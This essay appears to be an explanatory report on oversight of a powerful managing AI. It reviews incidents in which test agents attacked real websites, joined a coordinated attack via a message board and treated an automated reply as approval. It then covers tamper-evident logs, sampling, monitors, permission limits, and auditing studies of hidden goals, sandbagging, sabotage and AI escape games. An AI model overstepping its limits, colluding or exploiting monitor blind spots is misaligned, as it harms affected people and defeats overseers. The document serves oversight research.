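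The model had no authority to attack a real website, so this counts as misconduct. But the fault lay with the people who set up the test. Retraining the model to be more law-abiding wouldn't have helped, because it had been told the target was imaginary.

Anthropic's incidents also came from misconfigured tests. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. In September, Google confirmed events from May.

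### How long discovery took

The table gives the main dates, with days since the start of each incident in brackets. "Noticed" means noticed by whoever was running the agents. The Anthropic and Google rows give only the dates of the start and the public disclosure.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Notice sent | Public informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8) | 20 July, to Hugging Face (9) | 21 July (10) |
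| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September, to Services Australia (83) | 24 September (97) |
| AISI evaluation | 25 July | 28 July (3) | 3 August, to OpenAI (9) | 4 August (10) |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | – | – | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
| Google | May | – | – | September (3 to 5 months) |

AISI noticed fastest, probably because it was watching its agents while they worked. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching old records, which was possible only because it had kept them. If the managing AI made 100,000 decisions a day and residents waited as long as Services Australia did to be told about a breach, the AI would make another 8.3 million decisions before they were told.

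The time between OpenAI noticing an incident and sending a notice varies even more. It was one day for Hugging Face, six days for AISI and at least 29 days for Medicare. Hugging Face was the only victim that had already gone public and called the police, so OpenAI may move faster when someone is already looking. But Hugging Face also had matching records that settled the question within hours, whereas OpenAI had to investigate the Medicare incident without help from Australia.

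### An AI minister in Albania

Unlike the agents in these incidents, Diella, an AI system in Albania, holds a public office, at least in name. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement, the contracts that a government awards to private companies. He promised that it would make tenders completely free of corruption.

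The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister, Diella, and for its work, so a human still legally holds the power and answers for it. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella in stages. It isn't clear whether Diella has decided a tender on its own yet, or whether officials treat its output as more than advice.

Albania's government announced Diella's appointment without explaining what human oversight there would be or how it would stop people from manipulating the system. The state agency that runs the country's digital services both built and operates Diella. A company that loses a tender can seek an outside check by complaining to the Public Procurement Commission, but the commission would need to see Diella's instructions and records to tell whether the software had favoured a rival.

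In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging there. The allegations concern officials and aren't evidence about Diella, but they illustrate a weakness in Rama's promise. An AI minister can't be bribed in the usual way, but the people who write its instructions can be, and a tender awarded on corrupt instructions would look less suspicious than one awarded by a corrupt official.

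### The evidence for outside checks

Operators were slow to notice some of the incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their authority, but not all of them, so the incidents only partly support the argument that someone else should be watching. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, but OpenAI found the Medicare incident after the Australian government had missed it for almost three months, and AISI caught its own agents in three days. An operator that holds the records of every run can search them for misconduct on a scale that no outsider could match.

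But OpenAI began that search after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, or had dealt with it privately, OpenAI might have had less reason to go back through billions of runs, and the Medicare incident might still be unknown. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July could also have led it to the same discovery. Still, Hugging Face, which had its own security staff, may have done more to bring the Medicare incident to light than Australia's own agencies did.

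The stronger evidence for outside checks comes from what happens after someone notices a problem. OpenAI's staff knew about the message board in May and decided in June to let a test continue. In August the company knew about Medicare but took four weeks to tell anyone there. It also set a scope for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack that excluded the company's own decisions. A rule about when to stop a test, a deadline for telling the people affected, and an investigator who could choose the questions might have changed this, but better detection would not have. State attorneys general have since started to demand documents, and California has sued the company.

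OpenAI mainly replies that these were tests and that its products have protections the test agents lacked. It reports that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same security test when given ChatGPT's instructions and software. Its products also use an automatic reviewer, a program that checks an agent's actions. When OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

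This probably means that the incidents overstate how often an agent in ordinary use would do anything similar. But OpenAI produced both results itself, after the event, using an attack it already understood. Someone would also have needed to act on the reviewer's warnings, and the staff who received the warning on 27 June did not stop the test. The Medicare agent was also in a test, but this did not reassure the Australian government because the website was real.

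Human error also explains much of what happened. OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks, AISI left its instructions vague, and both Irregular and Anthropic ran misconfigured tests. An inspector who examined only the models might have missed these mistakes. An AI that reads residents' private messages because someone chose the wrong setting harms them as much as one that schemed to get access. An audit of the managing AI should therefore include the permissions and instructions its operator has given it.

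We also can't tell from these incidents how often agents misbehave, because they include only cases that somebody found and disclosed, and nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing happened. The exception is AISI's evaluation, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. But AISI had told these agents to attack something and had turned off a safeguard, so the figure is little help in estimating how often an AI that settles fence disputes would exceed its authority.

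METR's figures show why an average rate could mislead, even if someone had one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests METR studied, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were less than 4% of them. Among the 1,200 agents that used the message board, the share was 58%. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and did not take part. An operator might run the managing AI as thousands of copies, one for each street, and expect them to monitor one another. If the copies can communicate, a bad idea could spread from one to all of them within a few days.

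The residents of the virtual world would also find it harder than Hugging Face did to notice if an AI exceeded its authority. Hugging Face had its own servers, records and security staff, all outside OpenAI's control, but still needed OpenAI to find out who had attacked it. A resident whose messages the AI had read would have only the records the AI kept. Her position would be closer to that of Services Australia, which learned that something had happened only when the operator chose to send an email.

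## What records, sampling and divided permissions can guarantee

A resident who suspects that the AI has read her messages would be better off if the AI couldn't secretly change its own records. Engineers know how to build such records, and they can calculate how much protection these and several other checks provide. Suppose the managing AI takes 1,000,000 administrative actions a day, or ten for each resident, counting small ones such as moving a bench or renewing a lease, and that 100 of them are misconduct. A real operator wouldn't know how many were misconduct, but assuming a number lets us compare what each check would find.

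### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record of actions that lets people detect later deletions or alterations. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length called a hash (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

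The simplest design is a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. If the AI edits entry 500,000 to hide an expulsion, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 500,001.

But an AI that controls the whole log can recompute the remaining half a million hashes within seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. An inspector can catch this only if someone else already holds the latest hash from the original chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. Whoever holds the hash also has to be independent of the operator. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people still have to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems.

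Hash chains are slow to check, because proving that one old entry is still there can mean going through every later one. A Merkle tree is much faster. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The system hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then a single one called the root.

Suppose an outsider holds the root and a shopkeeper wants proof that the log contains entry 4, a record of her expulsion. She hashes the entry herself and combines the result with the hash of entry 3, which the operator gives her. She combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, then with the one for entries 5 to 8. If the final hash matches the outsider's root, the log contains the entry exactly as she has it.

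She needed three hashes for eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. After a year the log would have 365 million entries and a proof would take 29 hashes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* compares the two designs for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contained a particular event, whereas their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

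The same tree can show that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a method that needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries. The system it describes records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity and, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), brought this kind of log to the scale of the whole internet.

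Holding the root outside doesn't help if different people hold different roots. The AI could show the shopkeeper a log that contains her expulsion and the inspector one that doesn't. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can get around their checks this way. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the roots they received, or that the log's owner publish each root where everyone can see it. They add that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log.

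The AI can also rewrite anything it has recorded since the operator last published a root. If the operator publishes a root only at midnight, the AI can change up to a whole day's entries. Publishing every ten minutes would reduce this to about 7,000 actions.

The time, storage and money needed to keep these records are not a serious obstacle. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a typical delay of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of extra storage for each event. For the managing AI, that adds 48 seconds of delay and about half a gigabyte of storage a day. They publish their roots on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. At their prices, this would cost about $23 a day.

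### What the log leaves out

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has altered an entry since the outsider received the root. It does not show that the entry was true when the AI wrote it, or that the AI wrote an entry for everything it did.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the second limit by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the AI opens 50 private messages, all reported by residents, and logs all 50. In the second, it also opens a message nobody reported and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases and every hash matches, so an inspector who has only the log can't tell which history occurred.

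In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

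Their remedy was a second record, written by something the harness doesn't control. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Entries found only in the second record reveal omissions from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record are fabrications. This comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

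In the virtual world, the message server could record every message it opens for the AI, and the database could record every change to an object or a balance. Both systems would need to run on machines the AI can't alter. The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and comparing records would probably be harder in a world that runs for years and gives the AI many more ways to act. Zhao notes that even a second record can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded route.

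A second record also would not show whether the AI's reasons were true. If an entry reads "expelled for coordinated fraud", a reviewer can use the database to confirm that the expulsion happened, but not that there was fraud.

These limits affect what an operator can claim. Before anyone looks at the evidence, Zhao would have the operator specify the policy, the actions and dates covered, the records needed, who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For example, an operator might claim that in March the AI opened only private messages that a resident had already reported. The message server would record the openings, and a separate complaints system would record the reports.

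One opening without a report would disprove this claim, provided the complaints records were complete. If a fault had erased an hour of complaints, the inspector could not tell whether an opening that depended on that hour was a violation. Confirming the claim is harder, because the inspector has to match every opening in March with a report and have good reason to think that the message server recorded all the openings.

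### Reviewing a random sample

Even a complete and accurate log is useless if nobody reads it, and nobody can read a million entries a day. An inspector could take a random sample. If *p* is the share of actions that are misconduct, a single random action is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, the inspector needs

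(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), so

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

With 100 cases in a million actions, *p* is 1/10,000 and the sample size *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, explains a shortcut called the "Rule of Three". Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, the sample should be large enough to contain three cases on average. Food inspectors use the same formula. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) recommends 300 samples for a violation rate of 1%.

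The sample size needed depends on how rare misconduct is, and hardly at all on the total number of actions. If the AI took ten million actions a day and the same share were misconduct, a sample of 30,000 would still be enough.

| Cases of misconduct per million actions | Actions to review for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
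| 1 | 950,000 |

The last two figures are lower than the formula gives, because the formula allows an inspector to pick the same action twice, which a real inspector wouldn't do. They show that sampling is a poor way to look for a single terrible act, such as a secret confiscation, because an inspector would have to read nearly everything to find it.

At two minutes per action, reviewing 30,000 actions would take 1,000 hours, or a day's work for 125 people. Four people could review them in a month at 1,000 a day. They would have the same 95% chance of finding at least one case, but by then the AI would have committed 3,000. If they found one, they would still have to track down the rest. If they found none, they could be fairly confident only that there were fewer than about 100 cases a day.

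Aslam and colleagues assume that the reviewer always recognises a bad item, which is reasonable for a recount of paper ballots. A reviewer who recognised only half of the AI's misconduct would need to check about 60,000 actions. The AI mustn't know which actions the inspector will pick, so the inspector should draw the sample after the outsider has received the root for those entries.

An inspector can reduce the work by concentrating on actions where misconduct is more likely or more harmful. PCAOB's *Audit Sampling*, a US standard for company auditors, treats one sample as more efficient than another if it meets the same objective with fewer items. Suppose 10,000 of the AI's daily actions are expulsions, message openings, payments of new currency and seizures of property, and 80 of the 100 cases of misconduct are among them. The rate in this group is 0.8%, so a random sample of 373 actions,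 which two people could review in a day, has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

The other 990,000 actions contain only 20 cases, and the inspector would have to review about 138,000 of them for the same chance of including one. Sampling by risk therefore saves work, but the inspector learns less about the low-risk actions. It also depends on the inspector judging correctly which actions are risky. An AI that knew which actions inspectors ignored could ruin a critic's shop by repeatedly moving the road outside it, and each move would look like routine maintenance. An inspector should therefore keep sampling some low-risk actions at random and adjust the risk categories when one turns out to be misconduct.

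### Automated monitors and false alarms

A monitor can check every action instead of a sample. Suppose 100 of a day's million actions are misconduct, and the monitor flags 90% of the misconduct and 0.1% of the honest actions. It would catch 90 of the 100 cases but also flag about 1,000 honest actions, so only about 8% of its alerts would be real.

This happens because misconduct is so rare that even a tiny error rate on honest actions produces far more alerts than misconduct does. An operator that automatically dismissed a member of staff or suspended the AI at each alert would be wrong 11 times out of 12. But the monitor is still useful for deciding what people should read. Five people could review all 1,090 alerts in a day if each alert took two minutes. Ninety of those alerts would be real cases, while a random sample of the same size would usually contain none.

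| Monitoring arrangement | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor: 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Better detection: 99% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Fewer false alarms: 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two monitors with unrelated errors | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Two monitors with identical errors | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than improving detection. But the ten cases the monitor misses are hard to find by other means, because they are among almost 999,000 actions that raised no alert. An inspector would need to sample about 259,000 of those actions for a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. It takes less work to plant known cases of misconduct and count how many the monitor flags, although real misconduct may be better disguised.

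The last two rows of the table show why the choice of a second monitor matters. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will miss one case in 100. If they are copies of the same model, both may miss the same ten. If they share half of their blind spots, both will miss five or six in 100.

A monitor built from the same model as the managing AI may share its blind spots, because both were trained on the same data with the same methods. Wording that tricks one could probably trick the other. A model from another developer is likely to share fewer of these faults, though it may have learned from much of the same text. A fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the message server opens a message nobody has reported, can't be fooled by clever wording, but it catches only what its author thought of.

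A monitor can read the AI's chain of thought as well as its actions. In 2026, developers generally considered this reasoning a valuable source of warnings, but not one to rely on alone. A model may leave out what determined its decision. If training penalises it for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while acting as before. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were informative but false in places.

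Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed, which policy checks it passed, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. They leave out the chain of thought because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. For the virtual world, it would probably be better to keep the reasoning for investigations but design the main checks to work without it.

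### Dividing the AI's permissions

The checks above detect misconduct as it begins or after it has happened. An operator can also make some misconduct impossible by giving the AI only the permissions its work requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege.

| Power | What the AI could do alone | What would need someone else's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alter objects | Repair or move public objects | Demolish or seize a resident's property |
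| Read private messages | Open a message that a resident has reported | Open any other message |
| Expel people | Suspend up to 20 people a day, for 48 hours each | Expel anyone permanently |
| Issue currency | Issue up to a fixed daily amount | Issue more |
| Write the activity log | Add entries | Erase private content from old entries |

Limits on an AI's permissions must be enforced somewhere the AI can't reach, because an AI that can edit its own permissions could grant itself any permission. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which a separate machine decides whether to allow each action, and the software that runs the agent holds neither the keys nor the policy.

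Limiting how often an AI can act matters as much as limiting what it can do. An AI that may suspend anyone for 48 hours could silence 400 critics on the eve of a council election. With a limit of 20 suspensions a day, it would need almost three weeks, and the first critics would be back within the first week. Least privilege doesn't prevent misuse within the limits, so the AI could still suspend 20 critics every day.

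Under two-party approval, an action takes effect only if a second party agrees. Businesses use it when one employee approves a payment and another makes it. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent sends one after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of approving it. The click doesn't count as approval under the firm's policy, which requires a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment.

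If the managing AI is approved to clear a derelict district, the approval should list the buildings it can demolish. Otherwise the AI could get approval for three empty warehouses and use it to demolish the shop next door. A separate server should record the approval so that the AI can't invent one or, like GPT-6 Astra in AISI's test, treat an automated reply as permission.

Approval takes time, so the operator has to reserve it for actions that nobody can undo. Four people can consider 200 of these a day at ten minutes each. Approving all 1,000,000 daily actions at a minute each would take more than 2,000 people, and most of them would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. Zhao suggests approving a defined batch of similar actions together, partly because a long series of separate requests may lead people to trust the system too readily. Even a properly recorded approval doesn't prove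 that the person who gave it understood the action.

Waiting for approval does the most harm in an emergency, such as a theft of residents' savings. The AI could be allowed to freeze transfers for an hour on its own authority but need approval to confiscate money, because a mistaken freeze is much easier to put right.

Backups make more actions reversible, as long as the AI can't alter or delete them. This requires keeping copies on another system, under credentials the AI has never had. Regular tests are also needed to check that the copies can restore the world. With a backup every six hours, restoring the latest one could undo up to 250,000 of the AI's actions, along with every honest sale and conversation in that time. It would usually be better to use the log to find the damage and restore only the affected shops and accounts.

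The operator must also keep backups for longer than it takes to discover a problem. OpenAI found the Medicare incident 54 days after it began, so a backup kept for only 30 days would already have been overwritten. Restoring a backup cannot make the AI or anyone else forget a private message they have read, so opening one without a report is in the approval column, along with demolition.

The last safeguard is a way to stop the AI without its cooperation. An order to stop works only if the AI obeys, but withdrawing its keys at the permission server would make its next action fail regardless. The operator could share this power with an outside overseer, provided the overseer could use it only to stop the AI.

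At a million actions a day, the AI takes about 700 a minute. If someone needs ten minutes to understand an alert and decide to stop the AI, it will have taken another 7,000 actions. The permission server could therefore suspend a power automatically when the AI uses it unusually often, and leave a person to decide whether to restore it. The world would need simple fixed rules to keep doors, trade and conversation working in the meantime. Without them, stopping the AI would hurt residents so much that people would hesitate to do it. The stop would also block only actions that pass through the permission server, so an AI that had found another route to the database, as OpenAI's agents found routes out of their test environment, could continue to act.

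### Checking without reading private messages

Most of these checks expose residents' private information to more people and systems. If 2% of the AI's actions involve opening a private message, a daily random sample of 30,000 actions would show inspectors about 600 private messages. The log is also a risk because it collects in one place what residents said, bought and were accused of. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the information the decision rule needs, with limits on who can see it and how long the operator keeps it.

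The inspector can often check the AI's conduct without reading the messages. To check that the AI opens only reported messages, she needs each message's identification number and the times it was reported and opened. With these records, she could check every opening. She would need the text only to judge whether the AI responded fairly to what it read.

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their log for this kind of inspection. The log contains a hash of each event's content, and the encrypted content is stored separately. An auditor can confirm that an entry is in the log and unaltered without seeing what it describes. If she needs to read three events out of a thousand, the operator gives her three keys, which don't open the others. She decrypts each event and checks its hash against the log, so the operator can't substitute a more innocent version.

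However, the auditor needs the operator to cooperate. The operator could refuse to hand over a key, or it could lose the encrypted content, leaving the auditor with a hash that proves only that something once existed. Residents are also at risk because the system derives the separate keys from one key for the whole batch. Anyone who obtained the batch key, for example through a court order, could read everything in the batch.

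*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete residents' old messages from a tamper-evident log. The system erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes, and records the erasure as a new entry. The hash chain can still be verified, and the log still contains the AI's decision. But a resident who appeals after the erasure may have lost the evidence in her favour. An operator could reduce this problem by keeping the content of any case under appeal.

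Some methods let an auditor verify a claim about data she never sees. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommends work on secure hardware and privacy-preserving machine learning, so that developers can support their privacy claims with evidence. With secure hardware, the auditor's program could run on residents' records inside a protected part of a processor and release only the totals. She could learn that the AI suspended critics three times as often as other residents for the same behaviour, without learning who they were. She would have to trust the hardware's maker, and totals for very small groups could still identify someone.

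A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. The operator could use one to prove that all residents' balances add up to the amount of currency it claims to have issued, while keeping each balance secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future versions of their system could use such proofs to show that an event followed a policy without disclosing the event's content.

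Such a proof covers only the data the operator puts into it, so it would omit any account missing from the records. The policy also has to be precise enough for a computer to check. "No message opened before a report" is precise enough, but someone has to read the evidence to judge whether the operator followed a policy like "no one expelled without good reason".

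## Experiments on whether inspectors find hidden faults

The person who reads that evidence may also misjudge it. The calculations above assume a monitor that flags 90% of misconduct and a reviewer who usually recognizes an unjust expulsion. Researchers have tested assumptions like these by hiding a fault and counting how often overseers find it. Economists have run similar trials on pollution auditors and village officials, using independent measurements to check who was telling the truth. Few of the overseers in these studies came close to a 90% detection rate.

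### Models with a planted fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a known fault and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) as a way to test alignment audits, which search a model for unwanted aims and habits. They trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and teams of human researchers tried to discover the goal.

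Expert auditors are scarce, and each can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play it. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into a form people can understand. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

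The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were essential to winning the game. An outside inspector who could only chat with the managing AI would have neither. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do better at it than at an unfamiliar game.

A larger set of games gives a better idea of how much the tools help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to confess to it. An AI auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

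| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts the model's replies for it, in many different ways | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets it to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
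| A helper model that gives it raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

White-box access (to a model's weights and activations) helped less than these last three tools. On the group of models where it helped most, five white-box tools raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, though the models and auditors were different. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find the right evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor might hardly use the tool, fail to separate useful results from noise, or see the evidence but not understand it. More access therefore doesn't help an inspector who can't use it. Even so, the three best tools need more than an ordinary user's account, because an operator would have to let the inspector write the start of the AI's replies or bypass the chat format.

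The scoring in AuditBench is generous. An inspector who accused the managing AI of ten faults would count as a success if just one were real. Since every model had a fault, an inspector could never accuse a faultless one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on a mix of sandbagging and normal models. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test, which could lead an operator to trust an AI with fewer safeguards than it needs. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors then spent 160 working hours trying to identify which models were sandbagging.

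The auditors flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so they judged one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that harmless oddities can mislead skilled people. An inspector might similarly suspect the managing AI because it writes its expulsion notices in a strange style.

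Training was better at removing the fault than at finding it. After training on a single worked example of a test question, the sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers simply apply the training. An operator could do the same before testing whether its AI can defeat a safeguard, without first establishing that the AI was sandbagging.

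### Sabotage in finished work

An inspector of the virtual world would spend much of her time reading the AI's past work, such as its expulsion files, rather than questioning the AI. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inspection. An expert human researcher stood in for a dishonest AI. The researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions of them, meant to reach wrong conclusions.

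Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of these projects. They knew each project had an even chance of being sabotaged. They had the final report, the code, and a record of every file change and typed command. They could use AI assistants, rerun any experiment, and spend 90 minutes on each audit, not counting time spent waiting for results.

These auditors did little better than guessing. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, both chosen at random, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%. Auditors fully identified a particular act of sabotage in 17% of the cases where they had the chance, and missed it completely in 74%.

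Finding one fault didn't lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a serious act of sabotage, but none found the other two serious acts. Some of the sabotage was by omission. In one experiment, the researcher got a false negative result by ignoring a technique that would have made the experiment work. The managing AI could do something similar by not looking up evidence that would have cleared a resident.

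If the auditors had flagged every project they rated at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the honest work. At those error rates, if 100 in a million actions were misconduct, only about one alert in 6,000 would be real. Inspectors would probably do better than this on most of the AI's actions, which are far simpler than a research project. But the more an action depends on judgement, the riskier it is to assume a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

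AI auditors seem to have done better than human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage and GPT-6 Astra 26%. The differences are uncertain because they are based on only ten experiments. The auditors also found different acts of sabotage. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no human auditor had even partly noticed.

Repeating an audit helps. Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for a partial diagnosis, and a single human audit scored 22% on average. The better of two audits scored 34%, and the best of all the human audits of a project scored 47%. The last two scores are attainable only if someone can tell which of the conflicting diagnoses is right. The human auditors together still missed 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage.

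The saboteur was a researcher who knew the honest result before falsifying it, an advantage that an AI might lack. But auditors detected even less of the sabotage when the researcher could choose which projects to sabotage. A managing AI that misused its powers could also wait for a case that looked ambiguous.

### Planted faults and real ones

When researchers plant a fault, they have a known answer to score auditors against, which they don't have for a fault that arose by itself. But the score also depends on how they planted the fault, so an auditor could move from a poor score to an excellent one without getting any better at auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described a behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. With their best tool, more than 80% of investigations of the models trained on documents succeeded. The tool helped only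 modestly on the models trained on conversations, and hardly at all after the more effective training against confession.

Taylor and colleagues think real faults could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Their sandbagging models had been trained to perform badly, so they could do it without reasoning about it. A model that decided for itself to perform badly might write the plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. But a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist the retraining that worked on theirs.

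Auditors have also found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents found notable behaviours when they examined Claude Opus 4 and other Claude 4 models, which shows that the methods work outside auditing games. We can't tell what fraction of the real faults they found, because nobody knows how many there were. When Anthropic planted ten behaviours in test models, one of its agents found seven.

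Auditing games are therefore better for comparing inspectors than for predicting how many faults an inspector will find in practice. An operator could make the comparison more relevant by planting faults in copies of the managing AI itself, using several methods. It could also mix in untouched copies and reject any inspector who reports faults in them as often as in the altered ones.

### Weaker systems that supervise stronger ones

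Auditors missed most of the sabotage in those research projects, even though the saboteur was human. Residents overseeing an AI may face a harder task, because its successors keep improving. One proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI supervise a stronger, untrusted one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other to prevent it. They described ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating at a game is *G* and the supervised system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

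*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The overseer's calculated chance of success is 50% when the two systems have equal ratings at the game, and 1/11, or about 9%, when the supervised system is rated 400 points higher. A model's rating at a particular game can differ from its general rating. The table gives the overseer's calculated chance of success when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points higher.

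| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As villagers, identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
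| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

These figures already allow for the best use of intermediate overseers, where a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both sides gain one point at the game for each point of general ability, and the strongest system is 400 points ahead of the trusted one on both measures. Direct supervision works 9% of the time. With one intermediate overseer halfway between them, each step has a gap of 200 points and works 24% of the time, so both steps succeed only 6% of the time.

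A chain of overseers can help if the task favours the overseer. If the two sides were evenly matched at the game despite the same 400-point gap in general ability, direct supervision would work half the time. Adding one intermediate overseer would put the overseer at each step 200 points ahead, so each step would succeed 76% of the time and both would succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second would lower the chance that every step succeeds to 56%.

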